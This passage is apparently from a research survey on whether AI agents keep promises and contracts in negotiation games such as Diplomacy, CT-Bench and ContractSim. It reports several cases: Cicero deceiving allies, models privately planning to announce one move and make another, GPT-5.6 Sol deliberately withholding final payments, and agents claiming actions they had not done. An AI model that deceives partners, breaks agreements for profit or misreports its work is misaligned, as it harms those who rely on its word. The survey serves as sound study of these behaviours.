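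*AI Deception* (2023) disputed this using transcripts of the games. It found that Cicero had broken deals and turned on allies when they no longer helped it win. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.

Training a program to describe its plans honestly would not have made its deals binding, because the planning system could still choose different moves between an honest promise and the deadline for orders. Cicero's messages may also have helped it less than its results suggest. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it won mainly because of its strategy.

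### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four models from 2025 broke their promises. Each model played France in eight games. Another model, GPT-4o, identified the promises in France's messages and judged whether France's next orders kept them. The overall share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

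| Promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| **Mistral Small** | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| **Qwen3** | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| **Kimi K2** | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join an attack, a kind of promise that all four models often broke. This explains only a small part of its poor record. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

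Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would restrict them most, but some of the difference may arise simply because some promises are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires exactly the right order, and the judge counted a failure to act as a breach. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders that models gave in the wider study, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The judging was also imperfect, since repeated judgements of the same messages agreed only 84% of the time.

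In simpler one-shot games, models departed from their announced moves in about 57% of cases, according to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*.

Keeping on good terms with others may hold a player back. In tests by Duffy and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale when players couldn't communicate. When they could negotiate, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, when Every launched its AI Diplomacy project in 2025, it described o3 as scheming and manipulating other models. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory.

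Newer models kept more of their agreements in a simpler game of conquest. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players competed to capture regions of a map. They could negotiate privately, but nothing enforced their agreements. A mixed group of models kept 70% of their agreements and human players kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, kept 78%, but its private reasoning showed that it had sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed group.

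Negotiation helped agents win even though it was not binding. Agents that could negotiate won 22% of their games, compared with 12% for those that could not. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive others when necessary, its win rate rose to 33%. The other players received no new instructions, so the experiment does not show whether deception would still help if everyone expected it.

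### How far to rely on a promise

An agent that ignored all promises would be safe from broken ones, but it would also lose the benefits of cooperation. It can instead estimate how likely each promise is to hold. Suppose Ann has a 15% chance of winning if she ignores Bill's promise. If she relies on it, her chance rises to 18% if he keeps his word and falls to 13% if he doesn't. With *r* as the probability that he keeps it, she should rely on the promise if

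18*r* + 13(1 − *r*) > 15,

which means that *r* must be above 0.4. The original negotiators in Kramár and colleagues' experiment in effect always set *r* to 1.

The four models in Duffy and colleagues' study kept 24% to 34% of their promises of support and 70% to 90% of their promises not to interfere. At these stakes, Ann should ignore their offers of support but rely on their promises not to interfere. Past behaviour can still be a poor guide late in the game, because a partner that has kept every contract for 80 turns may be waiting for the right moment to break one.

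## Contracts enforced by the environment: learning agents and language models

An agent doesn't have to guess whether a promise will be kept if the game itself enforces it. The program that runs the game, called the environment, receives the agents' moves and assigns their rewards, so it can enforce contracts. It can block a move that would break a contract, fine an agent for making such a move, or transfer reward from one agent to another.

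### Learning to sign

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a training program makes it more likely to repeat those that brought more reward. Agents that learn separately this way usually end up defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony et al., 2020) studies a similar problem in a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of its original chips to another player or discards it. Once the players have used all their original chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a reward of 1, and tied players share it.

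If all three players throw their chips away, they tie at zero and get 1/3 each. If two players give each other all their chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But a player that receives chips and gives none back wins outright, so no player has a reason to give. Three ordinary learning agents soon threw all their chips away. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give.

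Hughes and colleagues then let the agents make contracts. On each turn, every agent could name a partner, a move for that partner and a move for itself. If two agents made matching offers, the environment allowed them only the agreed moves. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two regularly tied for first place. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, signed more contracts and threw away fewer chips. The total reward is always 1, so anything two signers gained came from the third player.

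In another version, an agent could still break its contract. If it didn't make the promised move within six steps, it received a penalty of 1, as much as it could win in the whole game. Early in training, agents moved at random and so broke most of their contracts. They could avoid the penalty by never signing, and would have learned to do that before they learned to keep a contract. The researchers therefore made agents sometimes offer randomly chosen contracts during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and later discovered contracts to exchange them. They gave away fewer chips than agents with fully binding contracts, probably because they still broke some of their contracts.

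### Moving reward between agents

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, left the agents free to make any move but let them sign contracts that transfer reward according to what they do. An earlier version of the paper, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), works through a prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 1.5 for defecting. The same amount works in Ann and Bill's parcel swap. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their parcel pays the other 1.5:

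| | Bill posts | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann posts** | Ann 2, Bill 2 | Ann 1.5, Bill 1.5 |
| **Ann keeps** | Ann 1.5, Bill 1.5 | Ann 1, Bill 1 |

Ann now does better by 0.5 if she posts, whatever Bill does, and so does he. If both post, neither pays anything.

Haupt and colleagues proved that contracts of this kind make every subgame-perfect equilibrium efficient, meaning the agents reach the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players expect never to reach. The theorem applies to games played in steps where every agent can see the full state of the game, and the available contracts must be varied enough to attach the right payments to the agents' behaviour.

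The gains need not be shared equally. Suppose Ann writes the contract and Bill can only accept or refuse it. She can add a clause under which he pays her 1 whatever happens. Bill gets 1 whether he signs or refuses, while Ann gets 3 if he signs. (If he would refuse a contract that gains him nothing, she could charge him 0.99.) Ann keeps everything above what Bill could get by refusing. This makes the split unequal, but it also gives her a reason to write an efficient contract, one that makes their total payoff as large as possible.

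Payments can also replace a coin flip. In Aumann's version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0, so the best binding deal was to toss a coin for who cooperates alone. Ann and Bill could instead sign a contract under which Bill pays Ann 3 if she cooperates. Bill defects because he gains from it whatever Ann does. Ann then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Each ends up with 3 for certain, and the environment only has to enforce Bill's payment.

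This works only if reward can change hands without losing its value. Money often can, but many benefits can't.

The 2022 version reports that standard learning algorithms learned socially optimal behaviour once agents could sign such contracts. The experiments included one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution control and shared resource use. Haupt and colleagues also showed that a wider choice of contracts leads to higher total reward, even when agents can't see the full state. But agents then have more contracts to explore, so the later paper adds a training method to help them find good ones.

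### Why both sides have to sign

A payment that one player promises without the other's consent may not have the same effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that such payments do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a lone defector in the parcel game gets 3.5 instead of 3, and each player can make binding promises to pay the other. Ann and Bill could each promise a large enough reward for posting that both post and get 2 each. But Ann can do better by promising Bill 1.1 if he posts and 10 if she posts herself. The second promise would make posting a loss for her, so Bill knows she will keep her parcel. He gets 1.1 by posting and 1 by keeping, so he posts, and Ann ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. If both players try this at once, both keep their parcels and get 1 each.

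With the original payoff of 3, the same promises would bring Ann only 1.9, so the temptation depends on the payoffs. If nothing takes effect until both have signed, Ann and Bill can't change the game in conflicting ways, because at most one contract applies.

### Four ways to make language models cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning). They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play against itself and all the others.

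The models played four games. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the parcel swap. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps 1 or puts it into a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally, so a player gets back only half of what it contributes. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player wants to go just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

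Under repetition, the models kept the same partners, knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and saw the results of the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved before. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can reveal whether a defection was meant to exploit or to punish.

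Some mediators can move on a player's behalf, unlike the one in Chicken, which could only give advice. The players know in advance what the mediator will do. In the parcel swap, for example, it could post both parcels if both players delegate to it. If only one does, it doesn't post that player's parcel. If Bill delegates, Ann gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by moving for herself. If he doesn't, she loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator won't post her parcel. This rule gives her the same protection as the program that posts only when it meets a copy of itself, but she doesn't need to read Bill's program.

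Under the contract mechanism, each action came with a payment to or from the other players, and the contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves. Each model proposed a contract or a set of mediator rules, all the models voted on the proposals, and they played the game under the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among self-interested players. If an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, the players can reach it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when they have a mediator or a contract, or when another round is likely enough. When partners change, the proof also requires players to see the longer chain of past partners. In each case, the players cooperate as long as everyone follows the plan, and otherwise go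 back to the worse Nash equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't rule out failure, because if everyone expects the others to reject the contract and defect, nobody gains by accepting it alone. It also doesn't cover lotteries. The mediators in the experiment had to make the same move for everyone who delegated, so in Chicken they could not have picked one driver at random to go straight while the other swerved.

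### What the models did

In the table below, 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that were scoring best.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified game** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
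| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, longer chain** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time, though much less in the public goods game.

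Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game. A player in a repeated public goods game can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can penalize the free rider alone.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though in theory it can be sustained with changing partners. The models punished partners who had defected in the previous round, defecting against them at least 80% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving them the longer chain of records that the theorem calls for made things worse. A shared record therefore can't replace a fixed partner if agents don't respond well to what it contains.

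The mediator did worse than the contract mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to it. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Models that signed a contract faced an easier decision, because the payments usually made cooperation the better move. The difference disappeared in the simulation, where users abandoned the weaker models. However, the simulation only changed how common the six models were and did not include agents designed to exploit the mechanisms.

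Some models gained more from contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. In the public goods game, it averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely and the researchers ran each combination only three times. A model that accepts poor terms can therefore lose by signing an enforced contract.

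Contracts can also confuse weaker models in a game that needs no enforcement. In the stag hunt, where hunting together is already an equilibrium, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

The contracts in *CoopEval* only set a payment for each action. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models negotiate terms in conversation for a longer game called CT-Bench.

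Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. To enter a red or blue square, a player gives up one chip of that colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal square. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. A player that has promised can still refuse when the time comes, which saves it a chip worth 5 points. It has most reason to refuse once it no longer needs help itself. This can easily happen if both squares next to the goal are its own colour, because the other player then needs its help right at the end.

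Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They told the models to be selfish, and in the main experiment each model played against a copy of itself. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen3-30B broke 94%. Players may have broken some of these promises because they had run out of the right chips.

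The effect was clearest when GPT-4.1 played Qwen3-30B on boards where each needed the other's help. In the games where Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a contract that the game enforced automatically, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Qwen, which had been breaking its promises, also benefited from enforcement because GPT-4.1 could now safely help with more of Qwen's moves.

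### Contracts in code and in words

To make such a contract, the models first discussed which squares each would supply a chip for. Another model, acting as a judge, turned their agreement into a list that a program could read, and both players had to accept it. When a player entered a listed square, the program took the chip from the other player. If that player didn't have the chip, its score fell to zero.

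In another version, the agreement stayed in natural language. Each time a player moved, the judge read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that square. If it did, the program transferred the chip in the same way.

The table shows what happened on boards where each player needed two chips from the other.

| | No contract | Contract in code | Contract in natural language |
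|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players reached the goal** | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| **Extra promises proposed per game** | – | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| **Extra promises accepted per game** | – | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| **Refusals to trade that cited the contract** | – | 74% | 94% |

Surprisingly, an enforced contract could do worse than no contract at all. Natural-language contracts and those in code both covered roughly 1.3 squares for each player. Each player needed two, so the players usually had to make further promises to cover the rest. Models with a natural-language contract made far fewer of these promises, and often gave the contract as their reason for not trading. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it covered everything. A list of squares may make the missing ones easier to notice, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

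Mistakes by the judge are a less likely explanation. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves it had approved. This check could not detect moves it had wrongly refused, but frequent refusals of this kind would probably have reduced the number of squares the contracts covered.

The contracts matter less when players can swap chips on the spot, because there is no later promise to break. On the same kind of board, these players reached 93% of the highest possible total score without any contract. With a natural-language contract, they reached only 64%, again because they traded less.

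The experiment was small, with only 20 boards of this kind, and most models played each board once under each type of contract. None of the models in this study or in *CoopEval* is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models might notice the gaps in a contract, but they might also be better at exploiting them.

### Who gained when one player could manage alone

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed its help. Contracts in code raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Nearly half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares, even though Red was in a much stronger position. To gain more, Red would have had to find a new route and a matching contract, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to do both at once.

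The models bargained harder when they negotiated over points. In these contracts, a player could promise to give the other up to 20 points upon reaching the goal. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points and they settled on 18. If both then take the shortest route, Red ends with 83 points and Blue with 57. Without a deal, Red could get at most 70 and Blue would get nothing. Red also has a reason to hand over the chip, because it loses 5 points by doing so and receives 18.

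The points contract enforces only the final payment, though, so players can still break their promises to pay for moves. It reduced such breaches from 32% to 30%. Across all boards, both players reached the goal in 62% of games with the contract, compared with 60% without a contract. The contract had more effect when one player controlled both squares next to the goal, reducing that player's breaches from 30% to 21%.

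Red also did better when it knew how much Blue needed the deal. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions, chips and best routes, but 5.1 when they could not. Blue therefore had a reason to hide that need, much as the block-moving robots had a reason to understate what their goals were worth.

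## Language models left to perform their contracts

If the environment doesn't collect what the parties owe, a language model has to decide whether to pay or deliver. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ContractSim, in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in plain language and then spend eleven weeks performing it. Nothing enforces the contract, and once the parties have agreed, they can't send messages, get refunds or renegotiate.

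The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer cooks in even weeks, which makes six payments and five deliveries. The customer therefore makes the first payment before any food has arrived and the last after all of it has. The customer has a budget of $200, and the caterer starts with $20 or $40. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes to make pizza, pasta and soup. In the harder of the six environments, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may fail to arrive and stored ingredients may spoil. Only the caterer sees these events.

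### From a document to a constraint

A program can check whether the parties have kept a contract only after somebody turns the text into a rule. Sajja and colleagues had a language model translate each contract into a list of prices, deliveries and payments, plus any clauses for when things go wrong. They checked by hand that the translations of the final agreements were correct.

Let *C* be the resulting rule and *h* a complete record of what each party paid, bought and delivered. *C*(*h*) is 1 if the record satisfies the contract and 0 if it doesn't. A pair of plans, one for each party, complies with the contract if

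P[*C*(*h*) = 1] ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the risk of failure that the contract tolerates, set at 5% in ContractSim. A contract thus becomes a set of acceptable pairs of plans. The rule has to apply to pairs because a caterer with $20 can't buy ingredients for long if the customer doesn't pay. Some clauses also make the rule more forgiving. For example, a contract may let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week or replace a pizza with two pastas, and *C* then counts this as compliance.

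In the riskiest environments, even a 5% tolerance is hard to meet. A caterer pays for all of the ingredients it orders but may receive only half, so it has to order six units of an ingredient to be certain of three. The ingredients for a pizza, one unit of each, cost $6 at average prices, or $12 if the caterer orders double. In one of these environments, a pizza is worth only $12 to the customer. The caterer can use some of the surplus later, but the two still have little to gain from trading.

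### The complier, the exploiter and the conditional complier

Sajja and colleagues programmed three reference players to compare the models with.

The complier gets as much as it can without breaking the contract. As a customer, it pays what it owes each week. As a caterer, it orders ingredients in the most profitable way that keeps the risk of breach within 5%, or in the safest way if none does.

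The exploiter does whatever earns the most against a complier. The exploiting customer never pays. The exploiting caterer buys no ingredients and still collects the money, because a complying customer pays whether or not the caterer cooks.

The conditional complier acts like the complier until it sees the other side breach, and then stops performing for good. This limits its losses but doesn't prevent them. Against an exploiting caterer, the conditional customer ended with about $144 on average, compared with the equivalent of $200 without a contract. It lost the difference in payments it made before it could establish a breach.

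### What the models agreed to

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which now have successors. Each model negotiated in both roles with every model, including itself, three times in each environment. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract.

The researchers valued each contract by calculating what each party would get if both were conditional compliers. By this measure, 85% of the contracts were better for both parties than no deal. In the environment where a pizza was worth only $12 and supplies were least reliable, just three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple bargaining program that gradually lowered its demands found some better contracts.

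About 23% of the contracts carried more than a 5% risk of breach even if both parties did their best. The models added clauses to deal with bad luck only when prompted, and these did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

### What they did with a contract

To study performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts covering the six environments, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of clauses. They told each model in the prompt that it had negotiated the contract, but the model was a fresh copy with no memory of doing so. Its partner was always one of the reference players. Including pairs of reference players, 27 pairings performed each contract, for a total of 4,860 games.

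The table shows how the models did when their partner was a conditional complier, which would have kept the contract if they had.

| | Customer: payments that complied | Customer's payoff | Caterer: games with a breach | Caterer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 94% | 347 | 42% | 54 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 92% | 356 | 16% | 41 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 83% | 366 | 29% | 55 |
| **Conditional complier** | 100% | 344 | 3% | 49 |

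As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol breached in 90% of games, the highest rate of any model in either role. It typically paid until it had received all the food and then withheld the last payment, and the caterer had no way to respond. Missing one payment out of six fits its 83% compliance rate. A caterer that expected to go unpaid would have no reason to make the final delivery, and the deal could then unravel from the end, as in an exchange by instalments. The programmed caterer didn't look ahead, so the experiment can't show how much trade would survive if it did.

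Caterers had other reasons to stop delivering. In one game, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then breached the contract on purpose because it had calculated that it would lose more money by cooking than by giving up the payments.

Some breaches were not deliberate. Gemini breached least often as a caterer and still earned less than the conditional complier. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers'. A caterer can fail through bad luck or poor planning, while a customer with enough money only has to hand it over.

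Difficulty doesn't explain the breaches, though. In the environments with random events, the models breached about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to keep the contract as when they had a 55% chance. Adding more forgiving clauses also made little difference.

The models were much better at protecting themselves. When their partner was an exploiter, they nearly always stopped performing too, though some took longer than others. As a caterer facing a customer who never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average before it gave up.

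### What the instructions changed

Sajja and colleagues prompted the models in these games to maximise their own payoff, then tried adding further instructions. One was to avoid violating the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so as not to be forced to violate it. Another stated that the game was repeated and that a model that violated a contract might lose future contracts with the same partner. With these instructions, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%. Advice only to plan ahead had no significant effect.

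Keeping the contracts cost the models money. When they were customers, their payoffs fell towards the complier's, though Gemini kept some of its advantage by continuing to breach. When they were caterers, they ended up earning much less than the complier, perhaps because they played safe by buying more ingredients than they needed.

An instruction that mentions future contracts gives even a selfish model a reason to pay. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 22 per game as a customer by breaching. A customer gets about 344 from a contract that both sides keep and 200 without one, so it would lose about 144 per future contract if it lost its partner. If a single breach ended the relationship, paying would be worthwhile for any discount factor above 22/(22 + 144), or about 0.13, so even a very impatient customer would pay. Better behaviour after this instruction is therefore not evidence that a model respects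 contracts for their own sake.

The direct instruction not to breach came with no such reward, but the models mostly followed it, which shows that they will give up profit to keep a contract when told to.

### How much the breach rates say about disposition

The customer's instruction in the original prompt was to "perform the contract in a way that maximizes your private utility". The prompt listed $0 among the possible payments and contained no mention of a penalty, law or reputation. A person who treated this as an arithmetic puzzle would also withhold the last payment. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol would do if a real client asked it to order food without mentioning maximising anything.

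But the prompt did ask the models to perform the contract, and it never told them to break it. They had to decide whether the contract limited the pursuit of profit, and they often decided that it didn't. A company that gives an agent only a contract and a profit target could easily get the same result. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the story to hotel cleaning or hosting AI models.

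Claude Opus 5 made more of its promised payments than GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer but breached more often as a caterer, so the results don't support a simple ranking of the models by trustworthiness.

Sajja and colleagues argue that a resolute agent would keep its contracts, because a partner that foresaw exploitation would refuse to sign. The argument holds only if being exploited is worse for the partner than having no deal. The caterer earned about 49 when the customer paid in full, so it would still have earned roughly 27 without the last payment. It might well sign even if it expected the customer to withhold that payment, in which case the argument gives the customer no reason to make it.

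### Broken promises that help and harm

Customers who withhold payment from a caterer gain at the caterer's expense, but breaking a promise can also be harmless. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* therefore classifies broken promises by who gains and who loses. It tests nine models in six games with three to five players. The researchers told each model which moves it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do.

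In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, somebody has to volunteer to prevent a disaster. A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Suppose Ann and Bill have both promised to volunteer. If Ann backs out and Bill doesn't, she gains 1 and the group still avoids the disaster. If she was the only one who had promised, she loses 5 by backing out and harms everyone else.

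The paper measures how often models broke a promise in each way when they had a chance to. It assumes that the other players do what they announced.

| | Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Gain | No harm | 73% |
| **Selfish** | Gain | Harm | 38% |
| **Altruistic** | No gain | Benefit | 28% |
| **Sabotaging** | No gain | No benefit | 19% |

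The breach rate averaged 57% across models, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the breaches hurt nobody, so the average overstates how badly the models behaved.

Selfish breaches are the closest to a breach of contract, and their average rate of 38% varies widely between games. In two of them, the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, every profitable breach hurts the group. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The paper's detailed results imply that models broke about two-thirds of their promises to contribute to the shared pot and three-quarters of their promises to order the cheap dish. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke nearly all of both kinds of promise, while Qwen3-30B kept every promise to contribute.

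Yet Qwen3-30B broke 94% of its promises in CT-Bench, the game of coloured squares and chips. A model's behaviour in one of these tests is hard to predict from its behaviour in another.

Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and judged how far the models that broke them acknowledged doing so. In most cases they hardly acknowledged it. The paper concludes that models usually break promises by pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than by deliberately deceiving. The evidence is weak, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and the models had not chosen the announcements themselves.

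### Breaches planned in advance

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its move. The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model.

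| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| **Public goods** | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 62% | 29% | 66% |
| **Bar that is fun only if under half go** | 37% | 49% | 99% |
| **Lake that collapses if players overfish** | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| **Project that pays by the lowest effort** | 0% | 15% | 25% |

In about 79% of these breaches, the model had already written in its private plan that it would announce one move and make another. The share was above 90% in the cases with the most breaches, but GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the volunteer's dilemma. It usually announced what it intended to do and then changed its move after hearing the others.

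These models look much more calculating than those in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, but the prompts may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues asked each model what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public, which invites the model to consider giving two different answers. The written plan may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its decision.

Groups with high breach rates could earn very different amounts. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama and GPT groups both broke nearly all their announcements. The Llama groups announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. Each player earned about 3 per round, the most they could all get. The GPT groups did the reverse and earned 2 each.

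Greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, the Claude groups broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped saying they wouldn't. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's breach rate fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds, but its earnings stayed close to the 5 that players get if nobody contributes. Claude's earnings did rise, from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with the 7.50 that players get if everyone contributes everything.

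### Whether models read announcements the same way

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same game. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. When Claude and GPT played together, they earned the same.

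The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, whereas GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding cheap talk. When the others promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too, then helps pay for the expensive meals they actually order. If this explanation is right, agents from different companies could sign the same agreement but differ on whether they treat it as binding.

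The figures don't fit this explanation very well, however. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents, while the others almost always ordered the expensive one. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they must usually have announced the cheap dish. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they usually announced the expensive one. An agent that trusted announcements should have ordered the cheap dish more often among the GPT agents, but Llama did so less often. In all-Llama groups, it almost always ordered the cheap dish even though the other agents kept announcing the expensive one. Llama may be slower to stop cooperating, regardless of what the other agents announce.

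One result went the other way, with two Llama agents earning 2.85 more per round than the three GPT agents they played with. The large losses occurred mostly in the diner's dilemma, where one player's restraint directly lowers everyone else's bill. The experiment shows that a mixed group can have consistent losers, but the cause is uncertain.

### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

An agent may also fail to keep a promise because it never had the means. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says it will remind a user of something tomorrow. If the chatbot runs only when the user writes to it and has no scheduling tool, it can't send the reminder, so its promise is empty from the start.

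Tang and colleagues distinguish three causes. The agent may lack the ability, as when it promises an email but can't send one. It may not be running at the promised time. Or the promise may depend on someone the agent can't contact, such as a colleague who is supposed to call the user back. They also counted two related failures, in which the agent claims to have done something it hasn't, or promises something feasible but doesn't use the tool needed to do it.

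They tested models on 293 requests, such as reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, and mostly explained that it couldn't help or asked for more details. When suitable tools were available, every model sometimes made a promise without using them. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. On a sample, its labels agreed fairly well with human reviewers' labels, and its mistakes were more often false alarms than missed failures.

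A penalty for breach wouldn't do much to prevent these failures, because the models had nothing to gain from them. When the researchers told the small models that they would run only when the user wrote, and that they had no memory of past conversations, failures fell by nearly half in the settings where the models could do nothing. This information made no difference where the models had a scheduling tool, because they failed by not using the tool. Stricter instructions removed most failures but also made the models refuse things they could do. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures and led to fewer needless refusals.

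In ContractSim, between 11% and 31% of the caterers' proposals, depending on the model, were not feasible. Some breaches of contracts based on these infeasible proposals would have little to do with the caterer's willingness to perform.

### Comparing the four studies

The headline rates count different things.

| | Who made the promise | What breach could bring | Rate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
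| **Sajja and colleagues** | The researchers | Money | 16% to 90% of games |
| ***Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*** | The researchers | A higher payoff, in some cases | 57% of announcements |
| **Shi and colleagues** | The model | A higher payoff, in some cases | 0% to 99% of announcements |
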